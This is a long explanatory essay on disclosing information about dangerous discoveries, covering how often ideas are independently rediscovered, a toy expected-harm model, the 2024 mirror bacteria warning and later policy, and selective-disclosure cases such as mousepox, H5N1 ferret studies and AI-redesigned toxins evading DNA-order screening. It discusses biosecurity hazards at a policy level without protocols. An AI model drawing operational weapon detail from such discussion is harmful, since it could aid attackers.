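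Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja used public data on fingerprint readers to show that a known terrorist could get past the fingerprint check at the American border by making his prints harder to read. The system's managers had never considered this. The remedy was to scan more fingers from people with poor prints, which improved the check even if terrorists knew exactly how it worked. If the government had kept the data secret, Wein and Baveja could not have done the analysis, but a terrorist might still have discovered the trick by luck.

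Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 homeland security officials. One complained of colleagues who worried about giving terrorists ideas, "as though the terrorists are incapable of thinking of them on their own". Another said that secrecy hampered his emergency planning but that "the lack of specific information would not discourage a terrorist".

These examples are about locks, borders and buildings, which attackers can inspect or try out, as burglars in 1851 did every week. Nobody can do that with a weapon that doesn't exist yet, so there is less reason to assume that attackers already know more than defenders.

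A danger that is obvious to attackers may also be obvious to defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a warning is redundant when a technology has only one obvious misuse. The argument for speaking up is therefore strongest when attackers would notice a danger that defenders would miss. This can easily happen with a border check, because attackers have a strong motive to look for faults while the managers are busy running the system. It is harder to show that this would happen with a hypothetical weapon, which may interest a few worried scientists long before it interests a terrorist.

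### How often do two people have the same idea?

The history of science gives some idea of how likely someone else was to find the danger. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle, for example, invented the jet engine independently in the 1930s. According to an essay excerpted in (Roughly) Daily (2025), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas documented 150 such cases in 1922, and the sociologist Robert Merton found 261 in 1961.

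Merton thought independent discovery was the rule, and that a discovery with only one discoverer was usually one that somebody else was about to make, as John Hedley Brooke explains in the *London Review of Books*. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the law professor Mark Lemley uses simultaneous invention to question standard theories of patents. He argues that if patents should reward only inventions that others in the field couldn't have made, the United States should issue very few, not 200,000 a year. On this view, keeping quiet about a dangerous idea rarely does more than delay its discovery by others.

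But a list of coincidences can't show how common they are, because nobody has listed all the ideas that only one person had. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) reports that 64 of 80 papers checked were simultaneous discoveries, 34 of them independent, but the 80 seem to be papers that its method had already picked out as likely pairs. Some famous coincidences are also less exact than they sound. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes the view that the supposed discoverers of energy conservation had found separate pieces, from which others soon assembled the theory. Someone who has found one piece of a weapon may likewise be far from having the whole thing.

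Attempts to estimate a rate give much lower figures. Matt Clancy tentatively estimates, according to an essay in (Roughly) Daily, that 2–3% of scientific discoveries are simultaneous and that an invention has perhaps an 8% chance of being reinvented within a decade. If that chance stayed the same each decade, the chance over thirty years would be about 22% (1 − 0.92³).

Clancy's review of the research, *How common is independent discovery?*, concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be important, and much less common for the rest. This fits the cases where secrecy failed fastest. A German physicist matched Turner's prediction about plutonium within about two months, and an outside researcher matched Google's secret circuit in the same time. In both cases, capable people were already working on a problem they knew was important. A catalogue could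 create the same conditions, because capable people could learn from it which ideas are important.

Even a published idea can go unnoticed for a long time. *Re-inventing Willis* traces the history of the branching process, a mathematical model of whether a population grows or dies out when each member leaves a random number of descendants. Bienaymé and Cournot described it between 1845 and 1847, and Galton and Watson rediscovered it in the 1870s. Fisher found it again in 1922, and at least four other people or groups did so between 1929 and 1944. The first rediscovery took almost thirty years, which would be long enough to develop and test many defences, even though the number of rediscoveries may suggest that discovery is inevitable.

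### Obvious to whom?

Specialists are poorly placed to judge what is obvious to other people. A virologist who thinks of a danger in an afternoon may conclude that it is obvious, forgetting that the idea depended on twenty years of training. Most possible attackers lack that training, and many are not thinking about viruses at all. Zawahiri, by his own account, noticed biological weapons only because his enemies kept talking about them.

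Hindsight makes it harder to judge whether a danger was obvious. After the Australian team reported its vaccine-resistant mousepox, other researchers at the same institution argued that the result could have been predicted, according to Lewis and colleagues. They may have been right, but they already knew the result when they said so. Stories also circulated of scientists who had thrown out their virus stocks after getting a surprising and possibly dangerous result. If those stories are true, specialists do not always predict such results.

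Repeating a result is also much easier than thinking of it. When OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University who had read OpenAI's account of it built and released their own version to show that withholding it was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe note that many people may be able to recreate a model from a paper when very few could have had the paper's insight.

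Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against judging availability by the most capable enemy. A foreign intelligence service may have its own researchers, but a typical criminal does not. However, one attacker who makes the discovery may tell the others, so a danger can become available to a whole criminal market sooner than the ability of its average member would suggest.

The law professor Peter Swire thought the open-source programmers' case for disclosure assumed that attackers already knew everything relevant, much as some economists believe that share prices already reflect everything anyone knows, including private information. Shostack + Friends Blog (2004) disagreed, because information also moves through restricted and underground channels, and suggested that programmers need only assume that attackers know enough. That assumption is more plausible for software, where criminals trade flaws,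 than for an unbuilt weapon, where it is hard to say what "enough" would be or who would be trading it.

Swire thought the open-source view applied only in some cases. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, he concluded that disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them and they can't be reached without also telling attackers. An army gains little by publishing its weaknesses, because it can identify its own soldiers and order them to improve their defences.

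### Many small disclosures

Each new paper on a danger may add very little to the risk, but the additions accumulate. Suppose attackers have a 20% chance of learning of a danger in time, and each paper raises that chance by five percentage points. After fourteen papers the chance is 90%, though no single paper made much difference. A fifteenth author can then correctly say that the danger is already obvious. Esvelt had this kind of accumulation in mind when he refused to cite hazards that were already public.

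*Protecting Sensitive Information* recommends voluntary restraint, even about material in the open literature. It includes "analyses that hypothesize creative attacks" among the things that could help terrorists, and many catalogue entries fit that description. It argues that people can be more disciplined about such material without formal restrictions on speech.

Withholding dangerous information works only if enough people do it. A researcher who knows that a rival will publish the same information on Friday protects nobody by waiting until Monday. When any one of several well-meaning people can publish alone, the least cautious may decide for all of them, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. But researchers often know only that a rival might publish someday, and delaying disclosure by several years may still be worthwhile.

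### A worked example

A simple model shows how these considerations combine. The numbers are invented for illustration and do not estimate any real danger. Let *a* be the chance that attackers learn of the danger in time to use it, and *d* the chance that defenders learn of it in time to prepare. *H* is the harm an attack would do without any defence, and *e* is the share of that harm that a prepared defence would prevent. Then:

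expected harm = *a* × *H* × (1 − *e* × *d*)

Publication tells everyone, so it sets both *a* and *d* to 1. With *H* at 100, the model gives these results:

| Case | *a* if silent | *d* if silent | *e* | Harm with silence | Harm with publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers will probably find it | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 76.5 | 50 |
| Attackers probably won't find it | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 17 | 50 |
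| Attackers will probably find it, and defences barely work | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 88.7 | 95 |
| Both sides will probably find it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 49.5 | 50 |

The top two rows illustrate the usual argument. Publication cuts the expected harm by about a third if attackers will probably find the idea, but nearly triples it if they probably won't. The two choices are equally good when *a* = (1 − *e*) / (1 − *e* × *d*), which is about 0.59 for these rows. *H* does not appear in that formula, so in this model a worse catastrophe makes the choice matter more but doesn't change which option is better.

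In the third row, attackers are just as likely to find the idea, but silence is slightly better because defenders can do so little with a warning. Publication would be worthwhile only if *a* were above about 0.96. Uranium enrichment is a real example of a danger with hardly any defence. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publishing research on it in the 1960s would have made India and Pakistan better able to destroy each other's cities. The same research would not have helped either country shelter its people. The decision to publish therefore depends on what defenders would do with the warning, as well as on how obvious the danger is.

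The last row covers a danger that is obvious to everyone. Publishing and staying silent are almost equally good, because defenders would probably have prepared anyway.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that everyone who learns of the danger is equally able to act on it, but publication mainly adds less capable attackers, who may fail as al-Qaeda did with anthrax. The model may therefore overestimate the harm of publishing, especially for weapons that require rare skills. It may underestimate the harm when there are so many less capable attackers that a few are likely to succeed.

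It also leaves out delay, except in the words "in time". Suppose attackers would discover an idea in ten years and need one more year to build the weapon, while defenders need four years to build a defence. If someone publishes the idea today, attackers have the weapon in year 1 and defenders are ready in year 4, so the danger lasts three years. If everyone stays silent and defenders learn of the weapon only when someone uses it in year 11, they are ready in year 15, so the danger lasts four years. Publishing therefore shortens the dangerous period by one year but makes it start ten years earlier.

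The value of those ten years depends on what else happens during them. Better general defences, such as earlier detection of outbreaks, could make the weapon less useful by the time someone builds it. But the techniques needed to make it could also become cheaper. Lewis and colleagues therefore advise judging a hazard by where technology is heading as well as by what is possible now.

Publication also cannot be undone, but a compiler who stays silent this year can still publish next year. This favours waiting when *a* is very uncertain and more research could narrow it down. It is a poor reason to wait when the defence takes so long to build that another year of silence would make it late.

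The most important omission may be partial disclosure, since the model includes only silence and full publication. Suppose *e* is 0.5 and a compiler privately warns some defenders, raising *d* from 0.3 to 0.8, but the warning leaks a little. If attackers had been unlikely to find the idea, the leak might raise *a* from 0.2 to 0.3, making the expected harm 18, compared with 17 under silence. If they had been likely to find it anyway, *a* might rise only from 0.9 to 0.91, making the expected harm about 55, compared with 76.5 under silence and 50 under publication.

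A private warning is nearly the best choice in both cases, so it is attractive to a compiler who can't tell how obvious the danger is. This advantage depends on keeping the leak small. If the warning to defenders raised *a* from 0.2 to 0.8, the expected harm would be 48, and publishing would be almost as good.

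## Why was the mirror bacteria warning published, and what followed?

The scientists who worried about mirror bacteria first warned a few colleagues in private, then decided that this was not enough. On 12 December 2024, 38 authors published a warning in the journal *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), along with a 299-page technical report. The authors worked in nine countries, according to the J. Craig Venter Institute, an American genetics research centre. They asked that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not real. They thought the ability to make such bacteria was at least ten years away.

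### Why handedness matters

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. The two forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but neither can be rotated to match the other. Chemists call this handedness chirality. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars.

A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. On its own it should work like an ordinary bacterium, because its parts would still fit together. Evolution works in small steps and could not reverse every molecule at once, so mirror bacteria can exist only if people build them.

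The danger is that immune systems may not recognise mirror bacteria. Immune cells detect bacteria with sensors that fit particular molecular shapes, and a mirror-image molecule may not fit, just as a left hand doesn't fit a right-handed glove. The immune system also cuts foreign proteins into fragments and displays them, a step towards making antibodies. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies.

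Bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin and gut, and a healthy body clears them. If the body could not respond to mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed the person. An infected person would be much like someone with a failing immune system, according to The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*. Animals and plants rely on molecular shape in similar ways, so the same bacterium might infect many species.

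Viruses and amoebae that kill bacteria in the wild also have to recognise them. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate and one of the 38 authors, told Harvard Magazine he was "absolutely 100 percent sure" that mirror bacteria would resist the usual viruses (*The Dangers of Mirror Life*, 2025). The *Science* article was more cautious about the overall result, saying it could not rule out a mirror bacterium spreading through many ecosystems and killing a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including people.

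Mirror bacteria would also have a weakness, because much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for them. But some nutrients have no handedness, and the authors think there are enough of these for mirror bacteria to grow in many environments, including inside animals.

### An old idea that few people had noticed

The basic fear was already public. In 1992 a group of scientists warned, also in *Science*, that mirror organisms "would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life" (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). They urged anyone hoping to make such organisms to think it through first. The economist Robin Hanson raised the subject in about 2010, according to a comment on *Technical report on mirror bacteria*, an online forum post announcing the 2024 work. Adamala and colleagues acknowledged earlier mentions of the danger but said nobody had analysed it thoroughly.

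The 1992 warning, which scientists published in one of the world's best-known journals, seems to have had little effect. Ornes reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met for four days in Virginia in February 2019 to suggest daring projects for the US National Science Foundation to support, and that making mirror bacteria became one of their leading ideas. The foundation awarded $4 million that year to a group that wanted to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells. European and Chinese agencies also paid for related work.

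In the same year, Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, began funding Kevin Esvelt's biosecurity research, which included work on mirror life. Esvelt is the MIT biologist who had refused to cite hazards that were already public. In February 2022, he described his fears over dinner to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Ornes writes that Relman was troubled instead.

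Open Philanthropy brought researchers working on mirror cells together with immunologists, plant biologists and evolutionary biologists. They spent weeks searching the scientific literature for a reason to dismiss the danger. The evolutionary biologist Vaughn Cooper told The New York Times (2024) that they had all done their best to "shoot it down" and had failed.

Most of the authors were sceptical at first, and some had hoped to build mirror bacteria themselves. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had thought the idea "inherently incredibly cool". She and her colleagues gave up their work on mirror cells because of these private discussions. Their decision is good evidence that they were sincere, since scientists rarely abandon their own projects over a danger they do not believe in. It is weaker evidence that they were right, because they reached their view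 in a group convened by a funder that looks for catastrophic risks.

### The case for going public

In the technical report's "Rationale for Public Release", the authors admitted that publication would draw attention to a potentially destructive development, and said that publicity was not always the best way to deal with a threat. They thought it was necessary in this case, mainly because well-meaning scientists would probably create mirror bacteria if nobody raised serious concerns. Those scientists might even make the bacteria more dangerous by changing them for convenience, for example so that they could grow on standard laboratory food.

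In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a University of Minnesota researcher who had worked on mirror cells later explained why specialists had not seen the problem. She recalled concentrating on one part of the work without the training to consider ecology or human health. She was included in the early conversations only because she also did biosafety work. Private warnings would miss others in her position whom the organisers did not know about.

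The authors also argued that publication would, for now, give little help to people who wanted to cause harm. Making mirror bacteria within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, with many skilled scientists working for years on a large budget. A reckless group would need legitimate researchers to do much of the work first. If those researchers knew the danger, they could avoid developing the critical components, and suppliers could watch for suspicious orders. Making mirror bacteria will become easier as science advances, so the authors wanted the discussion to begin while it was still difficult.

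This reasoning does not depend on the common claim that attackers would have thought of the danger anyway. Adamala and colleagues expect countermeasures to prevent only a fraction of the harm, and a warning about a danger with hardly any defence usually helps attackers more than defenders. But that rule treats attackers and defenders as separate groups. With mirror bacteria, the people most likely to create the danger by accident are also the people a warning might persuade to stop, and if they stopped, attackers would also lack the necessary knowledge.

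The claim that misusers would gain little is less secure. George Church, a Harvard geneticist and one of the 38 authors, said that someone "sufficiently mischievous" could "start with what we've already published and run with it", as quoted in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. His remark does not flatly contradict the rationale, since starting is much easier than finishing, but it suggests that even the authors disagreed about how much protection the barriers gave.

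Money is one of those barriers. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, suggest that a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might produce mirror bacteria in less than ten years. The lower figure is 125,000 times the upper end of the start-up budget al-Qaeda proposed for biological weapons, but many governments could afford it. The rationale is therefore more convincing as applied to terrorists than to states.

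The warning was mostly an attention hazard, because the idea had been in print since 1992. The technical report also raises the problem of the compilation effect, because it added a long assessment of feasibility and risk by experts in fields that rarely work together. Nobody could have persuaded the sceptics without such an assessment. Funders had ignored the 1992 publication, which simply stated the danger.

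Publishing the warning may have helped biosecurity debates beyond mirror life. A reader of the forum announcement pointed out that biosecurity specialists usually keep their worst fears to themselves, so outsiders have to trust that the subject is serious. With one public example, people could debate research funding and moratoriums without anyone revealing a second danger.

### Meetings, refusals and a funding ban

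In February 2025, after a meeting at Asilomar in California, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed an entreaty against creating mirror life unless research "convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". Two of the authors described it that year in Think Global Health and said that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped. Conferences followed in Paris and Manchester in 2025 and in Singapore on 28 and 29 September 2026.

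Many of these meetings involved the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit whose backers include Open Philanthropy and several other foundations. Support from people outside that group is therefore more informative. The German Central Committee on Biological Safety independently examined the 2024 analysis and, according to Cuéllar and colleagues, supported its key findings.

Some funders have said they will not pay for the work. In November 2025 Renaissance Philanthropy, an American organisation, published a statement called "Why We Won't Fund Research Towards the Creation of Mirror Organisms". Several other American funders have made similar commitments. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, took the smaller step of adding mirror biology to its guidance on research with "potential misuse risk".

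In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum to develop rules. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) also quotes the board's warning that further progress could make mirror life cheaper to create and so widen the range of people who might try. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a precautionary worldwide moratorium.

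The clearest change came in July 2026, when the United States classified the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes organisms more harmful. Federal agencies may not fund this research, so the National Science Foundation could not now support the project it paid for in 2019. But no binding global ban exists, and many funding rules do not cover private money, as the hosts of the Singapore meeting point out in The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

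Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) write in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that few people outside specialist circles have heard of mirror life. They want governments to explain it to the public, researchers and businesses. Low awareness makes it harder to win support for new laws, but it does little to limit the attention hazard, because a government weapons scientist is far more likely than an ordinary voter to have read *Science*.

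The warning has also prompted defensive research. Scientists at the universities of Strathclyde and Durham have proposed adding fluorescent probes to a sample and measuring how the emitted light twists, which might reveal reversed molecules. Nield reports in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that they ran no tests. Testing the method would not require creating a mirror organism.

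### Why RAND rejects secrecy

On 31 July 2026 RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments, published *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a plan to stop anyone anywhere from making it. In it, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) call secrecy "infeasible and destabilizing". They think secrecy is infeasible because the materials and skills are spread around the world, so no government could contain the research the way the United States contained much of its early nuclear research.

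Secrecy could be destabilizing because one country might mistake another's hidden research on detection or treatment for work on a weapon. Similar suspicions may have helped drive the Soviet biological weapons programme. Kalra and colleagues therefore want the United States to work openly with other scientific powers, especially China. They also want it to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is doing so. If they are right about the danger, the United States would give up little by making this promise, because a weapon that spread uncontrollably would threaten the country that made it.

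They argue for acting before anyone makes a mirror organism because they expect few reliable signals that someone is getting close, and by the first successful experiment it might be too late for containment. The organisers of an American workshop instead propose "evidence gates" in the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'*. These are scientific milestones, chosen in advance, that would each trigger a new review. The hosts of the Singapore meeting also want scrutiny to increase as research gets closer to a living mirror organism.

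Gates can work only if somebody notices when researchers reach them. That may be realistic for university laboratories that publish their results, but much less so for a secret programme. Gates could still help decide which open research should continue, a question that a promise never to build mirror bacteria does not answer.

In RAND's public strategy, Kalra and colleagues ask American officials to avoid statements that might start a competition over mirror life, but they also discuss why someone might want it, including the mistaken belief that it would make a controllable weapon. A suspicious reader abroad could take that discussion as a hint of American interest. However, RAND often works for the Pentagon, so its silence might look more suspicious now that the subject is public.

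### Research that doesn't need a mirror bacterium

To help find out how much of the danger is real, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has drawn up a list of research questions, supported by grants, about matters that are still speculative. An experiment belongs on the list if it can be done without developing technology that would help someone make mirror life.

Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the centre, and a colleague used computer simulations to study whether existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, and the results suggest that few would. The evidence that immune systems would fail to notice mirror bacteria is less certain, partly because the sugar chains that help the immune system distinguish the body's own cells from others vary in handedness across species. Fady told Ireland that the immune question "shouldn't be hard to check"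 with a laboratory and some funding.

A mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machine that makes proteins in cells, is harder to judge. It could speed up the creation of mirror life, but also make useful mirror molecules outside any cell. Fady would prefer that nobody built one, though he could accept it if researchers never put it into an organism. That condition would be hard to enforce, because a scientist who publishes a method cannot control what other laboratories do with it.

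The centre's test concerns what researchers have to build, but their results could also be hazardous. If immune cells did not respond to any of the mirror molecules tested, the finding would strengthen the case for a ban but also make mirror bacteria more attractive to someone who wanted a weapon. The experiments still seem worthwhile, because the warning that immune evasion is likely is already public and a reassuring result would correct it. Such a result would offer only limited reassurance, since tests on separate molecules cannot show how a complete bacterium would behave.

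### The doubters

In Cara's *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (2026), Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, calls much of the discussion speculative. He says nobody knows whether mirror organisms would be viable, competitive or stable outside very controlled conditions. The doubt about competition is serious because ordinary bacteria have had billions of years to become good at finding food, and a mirror bacterium that could eat only some of it might soon starve. Adamala and colleagues accept this handicap but think freedom from predators could outweigh it. No mirror bacterium exists, so nobody has measured either effect in one.

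According to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language article, British scientific advisers have also noted that reversed molecules might make a mirror bacterium less able to infect ordinary cells, as well as harder for the immune system to detect. This may weaken Adamala and colleagues' case but does not remove it, because their concern depends more on unchecked growth inside the body than on the invasion of cells.

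Other experts gave Cara much stronger opinions. One dismissed the threat because nobody had come close to making mirror life, while another was terrified that an escape would mean "we're done".

Nobody has come close to making mirror bacteria, which is a good reason not to panic but doesn't show that they would be harmless. The authors chose to publish early because the technology was distant. If the doubters are right about the biology, however, the warning resembles earlier false alarms about weapons. A government that believed the warning might spend years pursuing a weapon that could never work, as the Pentagon did with hafnium.

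### Useful molecules and deliberate attackers

Other critics worry that a ban would hinder drug development. Enzymes break down mirror molecules slowly and the immune system reacts little to them, so they can be used as long-lasting drugs. Etelcalcetide, made almost entirely from right-handed amino acids, treats overactive parathyroid glands in dialysis patients. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid, according to The Straits Times.

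Adamala and colleagues did not propose new limits on such molecules. They wanted to stop work aimed at creating mirror bacteria and to prevent anyone from making a complete set of mirror genes or proteins. But a technique for making better drugs may also shorten the path to a living cell, and scientists have not agreed where on that path to draw a line. Cuéllar and colleagues add that scientists alone should not decide where to draw it, because researchers may have an interest in protecting their own work.

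An adjunct scientist at RAND had nearly the opposite complaint. Five scholars, two of whom had signed the 2024 warning, had proposed points at which scientists would stop and deliberate before continuing towards mirror life. The RAND scientist replied in Issues in Science and Technology that this scheme paid too little attention to people who want to cause a catastrophe and would ignore the rules. The reply argued that such people cannot do all the basic research themselves, so the way to stop them is "to not do their work for them". Scientists would have to leave a gap, or firebreak, too wide for them to cross, even if that meant giving up some useful research.

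This objection is strongest once research comes close to a working organism. According to the warning, removing the built-in safeguards from an existing mirror bacterium would be comparatively easy. Letting careful scientists build a "safe" one could therefore give careless or hostile people most of what they needed. Restricting much earlier research, such as work on a single protein for a drug, would deprive patients of some benefit and slow attackers very little.

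### How could anyone tell whether the warning worked?

The warning will have helped if it stops someone who would otherwise have made mirror bacteria. Good evidence would be a laboratory that dropped a project after reading the article, or a funder's record of a proposal rejected because of it. The American funding ban is more indirect evidence, since it closed a source of money that researchers had already used. Adamala made her decision because of the private discussions, so it does not show that publication helped, though it is often counted as a success. But private discussions alone would probably not have produced a federal rule or reached laboratories that the organisers had never heard of.

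The warning will have backfired if it leads a hostile group or a government to start work it would not otherwise have considered. A document like Zawahiri's memo, in which the group's leaders said where they got the idea, would be strong evidence of this. So would two governments each citing the other's interest in mirror life as the reason for a secret programme. Such evidence might never surface, since Zawahiri's memo was found by chance.

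Less than two years have passed since the warning, too little time to judge its effect. In November 2026, RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) still estimated that the technology was ten to 30 years away. Someone inspired by the *Science* article who began work the day it appeared would probably still be far from success. If no programme comes to light, that could mean that the warning worked, that nobody wanted mirror bacteria in the first place, or that the work is well hidden.

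The immune experiments may provide evidence much sooner. If they show that ordinary immune systems recognise mirror molecules well, the danger to people was probably smaller than the authors feared, and the warning will have prevented less harm than its supporters hope.

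## Can a danger be announced while its details are withheld?

Selective disclosure means publishing that a danger exists while withholding some details, or giving them only to chosen recipients. Software engineers routinely disclose flaws this way until a patch is ready, and Google used a zero-knowledge proof to disclose its quantum attack without revealing the details. Selective disclosure is harder in biology, where there is often no patch to wait for and vaccine researchers may need the same details an attacker wants.

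### Two papers that appeared anyway

In 2001, Australian researchers reported that a mousepox virus they had modified killed vaccinated mice. Their paper named the modification, and readers worried that someone would try it on smallpox, a related virus that killed about 30% of the people it infected.

It is hard to see what the researchers could usefully have left out. The Australian government favoured publication as a warning to other teams, and scientists need to know what the change is to avoid making it. But the change was also what an attacker would most want to know. Lewis and colleagues think it gave away much more of what an attacker would need than the botulinum sequence that another group later withheld. Because the worst case was a smallpox virus that vaccines could not stop, they think publication needed a stronger justification. Some experts thought the paper was useful because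 it showed that a vaccine alone would not be enough and prompted work on smallpox drugs.

Holtcamp (2012) points out in *One Study, Two Paths* that the researchers and journal editors deciding whether to publish could not see classified information about smallpox proliferation. They therefore could not tell how many people could copy the change.

Lawrence Wein and a colleague wrote their 2005 paper on botulinum toxin in the milk supply to show how to protect the milk. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it despite the US health department's request not to, arguing in an editorial that the public should know about the danger and that open inquiry makes people safer.

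The milk study was a better candidate for selective disclosure than the mousepox study. Dairy companies and regulators are easy to identify, so the authors could have published a general warning and sent them the calculations privately. But the companies might have been slower to spend money on protection against the danger if their customers knew about it only in general terms.

### The bird flu papers

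In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist, told a conference in Malta that his group had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* cites 577 confirmed human infections by January 2012, 340 of them fatal. The true death rate was probably lower because mild cases went uncounted, but only the virus's inability to spread easily between people seemed to be preventing a pandemic. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes Fouchier calling his version "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result with a different experiment.

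Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, reviewed both. Its members had security clearances, which the mousepox editors had lacked, but no legal power over either journal. In December all 23 members voted to recommend that the journals publish the papers without the details needed to repeat the experiments. Scientists with a legitimate need would receive those details separately. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, there was no precedent for withholding the results of publicly funded research after their submission to a journal.

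The journals and the researchers agreed, but *Science* insisted that the government first write a plan for giving the details to "all those responsible scientists who request it". In January, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, paused such experiments for 60 days, and later extended the pause.

The government could not make the plan work. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that there was no good international way to send the details to the people who needed them, and that "no agency was willing to take it on".

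Laboratories around the world that monitored bird flu wanted to know which mutations to look for, because each had already turned up in wild viruses, though never all in one strain. Limiting the list to qualified scientists would have required someone to check credentials in many countries, decide who qualified and prevent recipients from passing the details on. Sending the list to more laboratories would have improved the monitoring but made the list harder to keep secret.

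American law was little help in withholding the details. The National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* explains that, under a 1985 presidential directive, the government may restrict federally funded basic research only by classifying it, unless a statute provides otherwise. Classification would have excluded most of the foreign laboratories, because only people with security clearances can see classified work. The United States also could not classify research done abroad. The Dutch government tried to use export controls on Fouchier's paper instead. Critics also feared that secrecy would undermine cooperation under the treaty banning biological weapons.

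In February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries met at the World Health Organization in Geneva and called for full publication. The American board then reviewed revised manuscripts, which had more detail on how the viruses spread, and reversed its recommendation. It did so partly because there was no other way to share the details, and partly because its members had concluded that the research was less dangerous than it first appeared. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's later. The board's original recommendation had delayed the details by a few months, and the argument over them during that time made the experiments famous.

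Lewis and colleagues suggest counting nature as one of the "bad actors" in this case. Publishing the details helps people who might misuse them, but withholding them makes the natural virus harder to monitor. Whether the board was right to give way therefore depends on whether misuse or the natural virus was more likely to cause a pandemic, which the dispute did not settle.

### A missing sequence

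In 2013, researchers themselves chose to withhold the sequence of a new botulinum toxin, and the journal agreed because no antitoxin existed yet. But the lack of an antitoxin was also a good reason to let more laboratories see the sequence, since somebody had to develop one.

Results contradicting the original findings appeared in the same journal's 2016 volume. Until then, defenders had reason to fear that the poison was untreatable, although an existing antitoxin could neutralise it. Withholding the sequence may have kept it from an attacker, but it also made the mistake harder to find.

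Keim, who had chaired the biosecurity board during the bird flu dispute, wrote a commentary on the reassessment. He accepted that scientists should limit dangerous research, but thought it "unethical to impede research competitors for personal, professional, or commercial motives". The discoverers may have had no such motives. But withholding a sequence also prevents rival laboratories from studying it, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a laboratory is acting out of caution or self-interest.

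In this case Lewis and colleagues lean towards at least limited disclosure. Botulinum toxin is highly lethal but hard to spread, so the worst outcome looked more like a new terrorist weapon than a global catastrophe. Terrorists would also have needed considerable skill to make a weapon from the sequence.

### Fixing the flaw before announcing it

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has asked for something dangerous. In October 2023 two Microsoft researchers, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biological security. They found that freely available AI tools could redesign ricin, the castor bean poison, so that the software missed nearly every version. Nobody on the project made any of the redesigned proteins, so nobody knows how many would be poisonous.

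A White House biosecurity official read the researchers' draft and told Horvitz, "You probably don't want to distribute this", according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025). The researchers kept the flaw quiet while others fixed it, as is the custom in software security. Wittmann told the Microsoft Research Podcast that the major screening programs had a fix within a week or two. The team then tested whether the fixes worked for other toxins and for viral proteins, 72 proteins in all. In about July 2024, it told the members of an international consortium where to get the updated software. The consortium now has more than 40 companies and organisations in ten countries.

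A preprint made the work public in December 2024, and the full paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), appeared in *Science* the following October. The team had spent 18 months to two years deciding what to release. Some advisers wanted everything published so that people could build better defences, while others thought the risk was too great.

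*Science* rejected the first version of the paper because it was too vague for other scientists to reproduce. The authors had explained why they were withholding some details, but the reviewers asked for those details anyway. As a compromise, the two sides agreed that the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, would control access to the most sensitive material. Horvitz believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed such an arrangement.

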